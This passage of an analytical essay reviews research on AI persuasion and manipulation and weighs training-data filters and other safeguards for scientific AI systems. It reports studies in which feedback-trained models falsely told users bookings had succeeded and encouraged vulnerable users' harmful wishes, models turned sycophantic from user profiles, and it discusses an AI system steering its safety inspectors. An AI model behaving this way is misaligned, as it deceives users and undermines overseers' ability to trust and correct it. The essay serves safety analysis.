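| Hackenburg and colleagues | Models without a profile | Change in opinion | Conversation | Gain of 0.43 points |
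| Hackenburg and Margetts | Strong generic message | Opinion | Written message | No gain |
| *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* | Generic message | Change in opinion | Written message | No clear gain |
| Matz and colleagues, first two studies | Ad for the opposite personality | Preference between ads | Written ad | Preference for matched ads on three of four traits |
| Simchon and colleagues | Poorly matched ads | Rated persuasiveness | Written ad | Slightly higher ratings |
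| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 without a profile | Change in opinion | Debate | Odds about 49 percent higher |
| Caffier and colleagues | Generic posts | Donations | Written post | Gain in one of two experiments |

The measured benefit of matching a message to someone's personality depends a good deal on the comparison message. An introvert may prefer a quiet ad to an exuberant one because the exuberant ad is off-putting, and might like a plain ad as much as the quiet one. As in the experiments on motivational matching, the benefit is probably smaller when the comparison is a generic message. A manipulator who could write a good generic message would gain only that smaller benefit from matching.

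Personalization can also add more when the generic message is weak. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left little space for the facts and evidence that seem to have made other models persuasive. Knowing which argument to choose may matter more when the model has room for only one.

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that people rated ads matched to their personality as more persuasive even when a pop-up warned them about the targeting. Critics of such ratings argue that the message a group rates highest may not be the one that changes the most minds. Carrella and colleagues reply by citing a long-running trial in which young people who saw vaping-prevention ads with higher ratings were later less inclined to vape.

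Other evidence supports the critics. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity. In the second donation experiment, people gave more after reading personalised posts but did not rate them as significantly more persuasive.

The format explains less, since the largest gain and one of the smallest both came from live exchanges, and written messages produced mixed results. The 0.43-point estimate is the most reliable for a short attempt to change someone's political opinion, because it comes from by far the largest trial and compares the same models with and without personal information. Personal details may matter more for purchases and donations, where people's tastes differ more than their reactions to evidence do, but the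 trials on purchases and donations are smaller.

### What a chatbot learns from replies

A chatbot without a profile can still adapt to the person it is talking to. If it argues for a higher fuel tax, the person might reply, "I drive 60 miles to work and there's no bus." That reply reveals more about what matters to them than their age and party would, and the chatbot can then suggest a rebate for rural drivers. Chen and colleagues analysed their conversations and identified strategies that included asking about the user's situation and responding directly to the user's earlier claims.

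The trials therefore measure only how much a profile adds to a conversation. The persuasive effect of everything a model learns about a person is hard to estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a written message from the same model, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to replies, but a conversation also has room for more facts and holds people's attention for longer. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for conversations.

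Some of the 2.32-point gain from the reward model may also come from adapting replies to the person. The reward model scored each possible reply using the conversation so far, so it could give high scores to replies that suited that person as well as to replies that would have persuaded anyone.

Researchers could separate these explanations by showing some participants the model's half of a conversation with somebody else who held similar views. Those participants would read as many facts as people who talked with the model themselves, but the replies would not respond to anything they had said. The difference in persuasion between the two groups would be a fair estimate of how much adapting to the person adds to the model's persuasiveness.

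Models seem to be better at using information about a person than at discovering it. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models persuade simulated clients. Accurate profiles made the models more persuasive and inaccurate ones had little effect. The models had the most trouble working out a client's profile from the conversation, and the one that did this best produced profiles that were on average 55 percent similar to the true ones. Simulated clients may not react as people do, but an experiment with human participants points to the same conclusion.

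### Persuading people without discovering their views

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that a persuader can reliably win only by finding out what the target knows and wants. The two discuss three proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five of them and starts out preferring proposal C.

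The target would choose A after learning two particular facts but B after learning everything, so the persuader must disclose the right facts and withhold others. For example, if the target values both safety and speed, the persuader could mention that A speeds up development and that C makes AI less safe, but should not mention that B also speeds up development and increases trust.

In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that always chose the proposal that best suited its assigned values. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. When the persuader could see the target's values and knowledge, OpenAI's o3 won 65 percent of games and human persuaders won 22 percent. When that information was hidden, o3 won only 6 percent, no better than the 10 percent the researchers took as chance, while people won 29 percent. In these games, o3 asked fewer questions than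 people did and disclosed about twice as many facts.

Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with human targets, who played an assigned role in the second experiment and followed their own values in the third. The percentages of games won were:

| Target | Information about the target | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | Hidden | 6 | 29 |
| Computer program | Revealed | 65 | 22 |
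| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51 | 34 |
| Person playing a role | Revealed | 66 | 35 |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43 | 37 |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94 | 54 |

With human targets, o3 won more often than human persuaders in every comparison, although the difference was statistically significant only when the target's views were revealed. It made very little effort to find out what people thought. In the role-playing games with hidden views, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game and still won about half. The computer program would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2 percent of the same conversations.

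People were easier to persuade than the program, partly because they were more cooperative. They often mentioned what they cared about without being asked, and may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals seemed equally good. Their choices almost always suited their assigned values at least as well as the program's would have, so they were not simply making mistakes. When people followed their own values instead, o3 may also have changed how much they cared about each of the proposals' effects.

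The 94 percent figure comes from only 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half of the games in the third experiment because the target's first choice did not fit their stated values. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the program because it planned poorly or lost track of information it had, rather than because it couldn't reason about minds.

The experiments are discouraging for the population–individual rule. A model that persuades people without discovering their views would lose little persuasiveness if a filter removed published methods for assessing individuals from its training data. And when o3 was given a person's views, it matched facts to their stated preferences, which takes no specialist knowledge of psychology.

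However, the experiments suggest that personal information can matter much more than it did in the political trials. In the third experiment, giving o3 a person's values raised its success rate from 43 to 94 percent. That difference was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their exclusions, so its size is very uncertain. But a person's preferences would plausibly matter more in a choice between proposals with different benefits than in a debate about whether one policy is good. The values came from survey answers, which the rule doesn't cover because they are personal data.

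### How much persuasive power the rule would leave

If a personalised conversation shifts opinions by 9.4 points and personalisation accounts for 0.43 of them, removing personalisation would leave about 9 points, or 95 percent of the effect. If personalisation accounted for 1 point, the most any personalisation method achieved in the large trial, about 89 percent would remain.

The debates with GPT-4 suggest a larger loss. If a model persuades half of the people it talks to without personal information, a 49 percent increase in its odds would raise that to 60 percent, so taking the information away would leave five-sixths of its success. Tappin and colleagues' advertising study implied a loss of 41 percent, but its model could only choose among existing videos, while newer language models can write a strong generic argument on nearly any subject.

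A real filter would probably reduce the model's persuasiveness less than these figures imply. They assume that the filtered model could not use a profile at all, but it would learn from news reports alone that conservatives and liberals care about different things. The filter could have a larger effect if it also made the model worse at adapting to replies, but general skills like that are the hardest to filter out.

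The rule would therefore do little to hinder an operator who wants to sway the public. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, training, instructions and personalisation, views shifted by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained an average of 22 checkable claims, about 30 percent of them inaccurate. Personalisation could explain only a small part of these shifts. The rest came mostly from general persuasive ability, which the rule would not restrict.

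The figures apply to models that mostly argued with reasons and evidence, honest or not. They don't show how much personal details would add to flattery, guilt or threats. Knowing that someone missed their father's funeral might help a model make them feel guilty, whereas knowing their age and political party doesn't help much.

### Strangers and long relationships

Nearly all of these trials involved a single encounter between strangers, often about a political issue the participant had no special reason to care about. The models received a short list of facts, while an assistant someone uses every day could learn about their work, health, friendships and regrets. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* acknowledges that the effects of longer and repeated exposure are unknown, and that some hard-to-obtain fact about a person might be more useful than the demographics it tested.

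Repeated contact also lets a persuader learn from failure. If only one of four kinds of appeal works on a particular person, a persuader who can make one appeal to a stranger has a 25 percent chance of choosing it. A persuader who talks to the same person every week and tries a new appeal each time will find it by the fourth week, and can start with it for every later request. Knowledge of the person would then help far more than it did in any of the nine-minute conversations.

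There is little evidence on how effects build up over time. One month after a single conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the original change in opinion remained. Further conversations might add to that change, or people might tire of the subject or grow suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid survey. That doubt applies less to a system that people already consult about other things.

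The gap in the evidence matters most for safety inspectors and other overseers who deal with the same AI system for months. The system would have a record of which of its reports they approved, which they questioned and what reassured them. A trial of this effect would need to follow the same people over many decisions with real consequences, and compare a system that kept a record of each person between sessions with one that did not.

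## How a system can steer a person without having read the research

An AI system can learn how to influence people not only from published research but also from what they write to it, what they approve and any record it keeps of them. The population–individual rule filters only the text a system is trained on before anyone uses it. The rule's value therefore depends on how much a system could learn in these other ways, and on which of them its developers allow.

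### Reading a person from ordinary text

People often reveal facts about themselves without meaning to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complained online about getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

The researchers tested nine language models on 520 real Reddit profiles. They first read the profiles themselves and noted what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status. The most accurate model's first guess matched theirs about 85 percent of the time. A model took about 1/240 of the time human readers needed and cost about a hundredth as much.

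That accuracy applies only to facts that a careful reader could find. The researchers recorded 1,184 of a possible 4,160 attributes (520 profiles × 8), a little over two per profile. But a chatbot can also draw out more clues. Staab and colleagues simulated one that chatted in a friendly way while pursuing a hidden task. After each reply, it privately updated its guesses about the user, then steered the conversation to refine them.

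In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that a language model had flagged as openly stating a trait such as the writer's age, gender or religion, then asked the same model to infer each person's traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5 percent of a person's history contained most of the evidence for country and gender.

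The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model tended to classify people who asked technical questions as men and people who wrote fluent English as Americans. It classified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A system that used such guesses to choose its arguments would often tailor them to the wrong kind of person.

Personality is harder to infer than demographics. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models the transcripts of 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences. The models' estimates correlated only weakly (0.27 at most) with the interviewees' own answers to a ten-question personality test. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) summarises earlier work on Facebook posts that found correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026)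 reports that much simpler programs also predicted the age and gender of Reddit users more readily than their personality.

If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.33 means that a model places someone on the correct side of the average about 61 percent of the time. In the earlier example of two vaccine messages, targeting was worthwhile only if the health department read people correctly more than 62.5 percent of the time. A department relying on this model would do better to send everyone the same message. The model's true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because a ten-question test is only a rough measure of personality.

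These results suggest that a filter for persuasion research would remove little of what models do well. The models were presumably trained on a great deal of personality psychology, but they were still poor at judging personality. They were good at inferring where someone lives, which depends on facts that no such filter would remove, like Melbourne's traffic rules.

### Learning from approval

A system can also learn to manipulate by trial and error. Developers often collect ratings from users, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, and train the model to produce more replies like the ones users liked. If users give a thumbs up to flattery or a lie, training makes the model more likely to flatter or lie.

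In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations.

In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to support a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and it learned to encourage them. Both behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

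Because most real users would probably not reward such replies, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2 percent of users were vulnerable. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say those users were gullible.

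Suppose 2 percent of users are vulnerable and approve only of harmful replies, while everyone else approves only of good ones. A model that always gives good advice gets approval from 98 percent of users, and one that gives each user the reply they want gets approval from 100 percent. The difference of 2 percentage points is the targeting gain, and training keeps pushing the model towards it. The model thus learns from the ratings how to recognise a type of person and what to say to that type, which is the knowledge that the rule would remove from its training data.

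This kind of manipulation is hard to detect. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Some attempts to prevent the problem backfired. When the researchers used another model to discard conversations with harmful replies, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but began talking users out of booking.

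The main weakness of these experiments is that they involved no real users. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the people who rated them, though about lower-stakes matters such as factual questions. Their result makes the general mechanism more credible but does not show that real ratings would teach a model to single out vulnerable people.

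More recent evidence suggests that the pressure depends on who gives the ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings at Meta. People preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and much of that difference came from cases where the user was right.

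When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, ordinary people voting on a public website preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In a collection designed to capture diverse values in five countries, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, by 2.3 points. Training a system on the website votes would be much more likely to make it flatter users.

Some of the pressure remains even when people are removed from the process. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model using an AI judge. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony than when they played those values down. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it.

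### A record of one person

Training changes how a model treats everyone of a certain type. If the system stores notes about one person and adds them to each new conversation, the model can treat that person differently without further training.

Such records already exist. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 entries that ChatGPT had saved about 766 people. ChatGPT had saved more than 95 percent of them without being asked. About 41 percent contained health information under the study's broad definition. Most of these recorded details such as age or occupation that someone had mentioned in connection with their health, but some recorded conditions such as opioid addiction.

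A record of a user can make a model more deferential. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American college students. They asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from each student's conversations. A short profile of the student increased overly agreeable advice by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT 5.1, so developers may be able to prevent the effect.

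Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern across 14 models in tests with invented users. Putting a profile of the user directly before a question made the models 6.97 points more likely to go along with a claim they should have challenged. Long neutral analytical text slightly reduced such agreement, so extra text alone does not seem to cause the problem. If an overseer wrongly believes that a design is safe, a system that has information about that belief and agrees with it is dangerous even if it never tries to persuade anyone.

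*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses its records of customers to persuade them. It plays an insurance agent who talks to the same customers every year about renewing their car insurance. It records what each customer said, which of six kinds of appeal worked, how their trust changed and what concessions they accepted. To build up experience, the system writes three possible replies at each turn, and an automated referee scores them. The system stores the best reply with an explanation of why it suited that customer, and consults these explanations in later conversations.

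The language model never changes, so all the improvement comes from the notes. With two models, the replies scored 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 for persuasive appeal, higher than those of other memory systems. However, the 60 customers were simulated, and a real customer might notice the pattern or find a cheaper insurer. The design still shows how a system could build its own matching knowledge about one person, which would fit that person better than any finding about people of the same type.

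### Heart rate and pupil size

A system with sensors can collect information that a person never states. *Sensed but Not Told* describes an experiment with 24 people who wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the person held. In two of these, the model received summaries of the measurements after each turn and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. During the first half of the experiment, the participants did not know that the model was receiving their measurements.

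During that half, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole experiment, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements (53 percent) and in 12 of 46 without them (26 percent).

These are large effects, but the experiment was small and its design leaves the cause unclear. The model received the measurements and the instructions to adapt together, so either could have made the difference. It also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements when it had both, which may have been more persuasive even if it misjudged people's moods. Researchers could test whether the measurements mattered by giving the model the same instructions with another person's measurements.

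If the measurements did help, the rule would not stop a system from using them. The link between a racing heart and strong emotion is basic physiology, and a biomedical system has to learn it. Such a system is also more likely than most to receive data from heart monitors and other medical devices.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

The largest study of manipulation by a language model, by Akbulut and colleagues, involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and did not use profiles or sensors. Each person considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two fictional health supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after looking into the subject.

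The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. One group read cards that favoured one side. The other two talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one of these groups. For the other, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of success. People who were neutral or already leaned toward the promoted side had to move at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale. People who leaned the other way had to change sides. The percentages who did so were:

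| Subject and starting view | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, neutral or leaning toward | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance, leaning against | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Public policy, neutral or leaning toward | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Public policy, leaning against | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Health, neutral or leaning toward | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health, leaning against | 46 | 41 | 55 |

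The researchers also offered people choices that seemed to involve real money. In finance, 62 percent of those who talked with the manipulative model put some of a bonus into their chosen investment, compared with 52 percent of those who read the cards. In health, about one person in ten gave up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement, and the groups did not differ significantly. Results often differed between India and the other two countries, so they may not apply elsewhere.

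The effect relative to the cards was smallest in health, partly because the health cards worked so well. They presented the arguments as reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Among people who were neutral or already leaned toward the promoted side, the manipulative model succeeded more often in health (59 percent) than in finance (49 percent).

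People also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable in conversations about health than in others. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions. A system built for medicine might not have this limitation, so the results are weak evidence that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

The researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency, but only in the public policy conversations. The model told to manipulate used at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies, compared with 8.8 percent for the model with only a hidden goal. Yet the two models were about equally successful there, and the small differences between them were not statistically significant.

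One reason may be that some tactics put people off. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely when the model blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Effects in opposite directions would partly cancel out. But these are only associations. The model might have appealed to fear mostly with people who were already resisting, which would make those appeals look less effective than they were.

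Both models also had the same goal and could make the same ordinary arguments for it, and those arguments may account for most of the persuasion. Errors in counting tactics could also hide a connection. The language model that looked for tactics agreed with experts on about 95 percent of clear examples, but with ordinary people on only 57 percent of difficult ones. The instruction to manipulate did have an effect in health, where it raised the share of people who changed sides from 41 to 55 percent.

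The rule would have removed little that Gemini needed in these conversations. Gemini had no information about a person beyond what they told it, and its tactics, such as fear, guilt and social pressure, rely on mechanism knowledge that applies to almost anyone.

### Protecting users

The three threats described at the start were that a system might manipulate its users without anyone intending it, influence its overseers, or help an operator sway the public.

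The rule gives users very little protection against a system that learns from their approval. It might help somewhat at first, because training can only reinforce replies that the model sometimes produces, and a model that knows fewer ways to manipulate people might take longer to find one that works. But the model Williams and colleagues used behaved almost entirely well in most settings before training and still became manipulative within a few rounds. A filter that made harmful replies somewhat rarer at the start would probably only delay the problem.

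The rule also wouldn't stop a model from agreeing too readily with someone whose profile it has, because that requires only information about the person's views. This threat is small with or without the rule if developers neither train a scientific system on its users' ratings nor let it keep profiles of them.

### Protecting a few overseers

The case for the rule is strongest for a scientific system that deals with very few people. Suppose developers train it only on problems with checkable answers, such as whether a predicted protein structure matches a laboratory measurement, so it never learns from anyone's approval. It has no sensors, and the developers erase its memory after every session. It then has to persuade a safety inspector it knows only from a few emails. Its main source of ideas is what it read before deployment, and published methods for assessing people could help it learn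 more about the inspector from those emails.

In the earlier example, only one of four kinds of appeal works on a given person, so a system that guesses has a 25 percent chance of winning over the inspector. If individual-targeting knowledge would raise that chance to 40 percent, removing the knowledge makes the inspector noticeably safer. The relative benefit is larger if three inspectors must each approve the work independently, because the chance of winning over all three falls from 6.4 percent (0.4³) to 1.6 percent (0.25³).

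Most of this advantage disappears if the system can remember which appeals it has tried. If it tried a different appeal on the same inspector every week, it would need an average of 2.5 weeks to find the right one by guessing. If its first choice had a 40 percent chance of being right, and the other appeals split the remaining chance equally, it would need an average of 2.2 weeks. The rule would then delay the system by about two days.

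Even in the best case, closing the other routes also makes individual-targeting knowledge less useful. A system with no information about an inspector cannot tailor a message to that inspector, however many studies it was trained on. Williams and colleagues similarly note that a model usually has no information about the paid workers who rate its replies during training, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Population-level findings and mechanism knowledge are both useful for such tricks. The rule keeps the population-level findings and does not clearly remove the mechanism knowledge.

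The rule therefore adds most when a system has some information about its overseers but no chance to learn from their reactions, as in the example of the few emails. The rule could plausibly reduce a real danger there, and successfully deceiving a safety inspector could be serious enough to make even a modest reduction worthwhile. Nobody has tested how large the reduction would be, and the system would still learn a good deal about reading people from the rest of its training text.

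### Stopping an operator's campaign

An operator who wants to sway the public loses almost nothing under the rule. The operator's system still has the findings about which messages and messengers work, and small average shifts add up across a large population. At most, the operator loses the extra effect of personalisation, which was about a twentieth of the total effect in the largest trial of political conversations.

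AI systems are already highly persuasive in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for conversations with human persuaders. Among the 2,782 participants contacted again five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human effect to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. This fading would limit a campaign meant to change a country's views permanently, but an operator could time a campaign for the last few weeks before a vote.

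An operator may not need to hide the goal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted certain products to shoppers. When the researchers told shoppers about this in advance and labelled the products as sponsored, 55.5 percent still chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, 40.7 percent did, perhaps because it had to promote the products more gently.

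A company that operates the system can also add its customer records to the instructions, test several versions of a message on its own audience and keep whichever works best. This would replace much of the knowledge the filter removed about matching messages to people, using results from the people the company wants to influence. If the filtered system still performed worse, the company could switch to a general chatbot, because the rule applies only to scientific systems.

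## Other lines that could be drawn instead

Developers who want a scientific AI to be less able to manipulate people could divide knowledge in other ways, or leave the training data alone and limit how people use the system. Each option can be judged by whether its line is principled, whether anyone can apply it, and whether it matches the risk. The population–individual rule has trouble with all three because most knowledge about particular people comes from studying groups, a filter has to judge passages by their possible uses, and language models already persuade people well without knowing much about them.

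### Removing whole fields

Skladany proposes "datarails", legal limits on what developers may include in training data. These limits would keep behavioural economics and neuroscience out of general AI models. The banned topics would include loss aversion, herd behaviour, anchoring (the pull of the first number a person hears), present bias (the tendency to favour immediate rewards), and research on how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions.

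Skladany argues that controlling a model's replies requires developers to anticipate every trick a user might try. One hacker reportedly got bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT by telling it they were playing a game. Manipulation can be harder to spot than a bomb recipe, because a chatbot could mix an occasional falsehood into mostly accurate statements. Checking a dataset before training is simpler, especially since the developer assembled it.

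To enforce the ban, companies would document their filtering and disclose a random sample of their data. Governments and paid hackers would also try to extract banned material from finished models. The sample would have to be large. If one document in 100,000 contained banned research, a dataset of 400 million documents would include 4,000 of them, but a random sample of 10,000 would include none about 90 percent of the time.

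Whole fields are easier to filter than individual-targeting knowledge, because journal names and subject headings identify much of the research and nobody has to decide whether a finding describes a population or helps someone steer a person. A ban on whole fields would also cover some mechanism knowledge that the population–individual rule does not clearly remove, such as the research on loss aversion behind the New York financial aid reminders.

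Academic fields are a poor guide to what would help a manipulator. The motivational interviewing manual, the vaccine hesitancy questionnaire and the tobacco companies' profiles of smokers come from counselling, health research and marketing, so a ban on other fields, such as neuroscience, would probably leave all three in the training data. It would also remove a paper on how strokes damage speech, which is useful to doctors but would hardly help a manipulator.

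Skladany concedes that a model might discover people's weaknesses from the way they communicate, but does not see this as a reason to give up on limiting the data. That reply is fair for obscure findings but less convincing for loss aversion and social pressure, which appear in many advertisements and arguments. Rediscovery would also make the limits harder to enforce, since a model that explains loss aversion to a hacker might have learned about it from a newspaper.

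For a biomedical system, the exceptions matter more than the ban. Skladany would consider allowing the banned research in specialised tools for medicine, public health and education, with a firewall between these tools and other AI programs, the internet and other training data. The firewall would make it hard for a system to run a public campaign, but it would not protect the researchers and safety inspectors who work with the system directly. Strict separation from other training data would also be impractical for a language model, which needs a lot of ordinary text to understand requests.

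### Dividing by manner of influence

Developers could instead remove techniques that bypass people's reasoning and keep techniques that inform them. This line follows the definition of manipulation, so it is more principled than dividing by academic field. It would also correct two mistakes of the population–individual rule, by removing advice on misleading millions of people with a false poster and keeping advice on choosing an honest explanation to suit a worried patient.

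The line is hard to apply to a graphic cigarette warning. Suppose a packet carries a photograph of a diseased lung and the words "Smoking causes lung cancer." The statement is true, the government's aim is obvious, and the smoker can think about the warning for as long as they like, all of which are features of rational persuasion. But the photograph is meant to frighten people, and appeals to fear are one of the eight manipulative tactics that Akbulut and colleagues looked for in Gemini's replies.

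One test is whether the photograph makes people's beliefs more accurate. Suppose a smoker's risk of a disease is 15 percent, but the smoker believes it is 5 percent. A photograph that raises the smoker's estimate to 14 percent has informed them, even if it did so through fear, but one that raises it to 40 percent has misled them. The same photograph could inform one smoker and mislead another who already overestimated the danger.

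Even this test is incomplete, because a smoker might know the exact risk and still quit only because the picture is disgusting. One person could say the picture bypassed the smoker's reasoning, while another could say it helped the smoker properly consider, for the first time, what the disease would be like. A research paper reporting that graphic warnings raised quit attempts by 3 points would not show which of them was right.

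Several of the other tactics raise the same problem. Telling someone that nine in ten of their neighbours have been vaccinated puts social pressure on them, but if the figure is true, it is also useful information. False promises and false urgency are easier to classify because they are dishonest by definition. A filter could remove only instructions for deceiving people, but it would then have to decide what to do with guides that describe scams to help people avoid them. Even the study by Akbulut and colleagues includes definitions and examples of all eight tactics.

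The line works better for a system's replies than for its training data. A developer who reviews a conversation can check whether a claim is true, whether a deadline is real and what the system was trying to achieve. A paper about deadlines doesn't contain this information, because the same technique can be honest in one conversation and dishonest in another. Some cases would still be hard to judge, as they were for the language model that checked Gemini's replies.

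A line based on manner of influence matches the risk of manipulation more closely than the other lines do, but it would not make a system much less persuasive. A filter that removed every manipulative technique would leave ordinary arguments, which probably accounted for most of Gemini's persuasive effect in the public policy conversations.

### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering training data removes knowledge for everyone who uses the model, including counsellors and health departments. Knowledge localisation avoids this by storing the knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can switch off. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by trying to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia.

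The researchers reserved a small part of each layer of the model for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched those parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The model trained normally on the remaining articles. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

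One experiment compared a model with localised knowledge to two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At the same level of general ability, the model with localised knowledge was, as intended, worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. It needed about 5 percent more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same general ability.

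The strict filter removed more biology than the weak one, but it disproportionately damaged performance on neighbouring subjects. Any plan to remove whole fields, including Skladany's, could cause similar damage. The model with localised knowledge did better on the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, though not as well as the weakly filtered one.

Localisation is also less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering is. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on simple stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter that missed this text would have let the model learn from all of it. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount.

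The researchers found evidence that this happens because the reserved part already contains most of the model's Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish text mainly changes that part. The leak shrank as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

This tolerance would help with the population–individual rule, because careful people can disagree about which passages it covers. Developers could label the clear cases and leave the disputed ones unlabelled. But Spanish is much easier to distinguish from English than "reminder letters work" is from "reminder letters work on anxious patients". Some harmless findings about reminder letters might end up in the reserved part and be removed with it. Nobody appears to have tested localisation on passages this similar.

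One training run can produce both a version with the knowledge and a version without it. If this added 5 percent to the computing needed for an ordinary run, it would take slightly more than half the computing of training two models separately. A clinic could use the complete version to train counsellors, while a laboratory used the reduced version for drug research. The complete version would still be dangerous if misused, so the developer would have to control who could use it and protect it from theft.

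A developer who uses localisation must still decide what to remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the approach that Shilov and colleagues improved, notes that designers must first have an idea of what capability or information they want to localise. The developer could use the population–individual rule, Skladany's list or the manner of influence as the criterion, but would then face the problems of whichever one they chose.

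The evidence is also preliminary. The models were far smaller than current systems, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do with the knowledge. Restoring the missing biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, as it did for the strictly filtered model. Shilov and colleagues expect that someone could get around the removal by supplying the missing information in a request, as with filtering.

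### Restricting the use of personal data

A law can control personal data, which a training-data filter can't do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) does this for political advertising and has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/900*.

The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to show an advertisement only to a specific person or group, or to exclude them. It allows online targeting with personal data only under three conditions:

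- The organisation that controls the data collected it from the person concerned.
- That person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting does not involve profiling people with sensitive data, such as data on their political opinions or religious beliefs.

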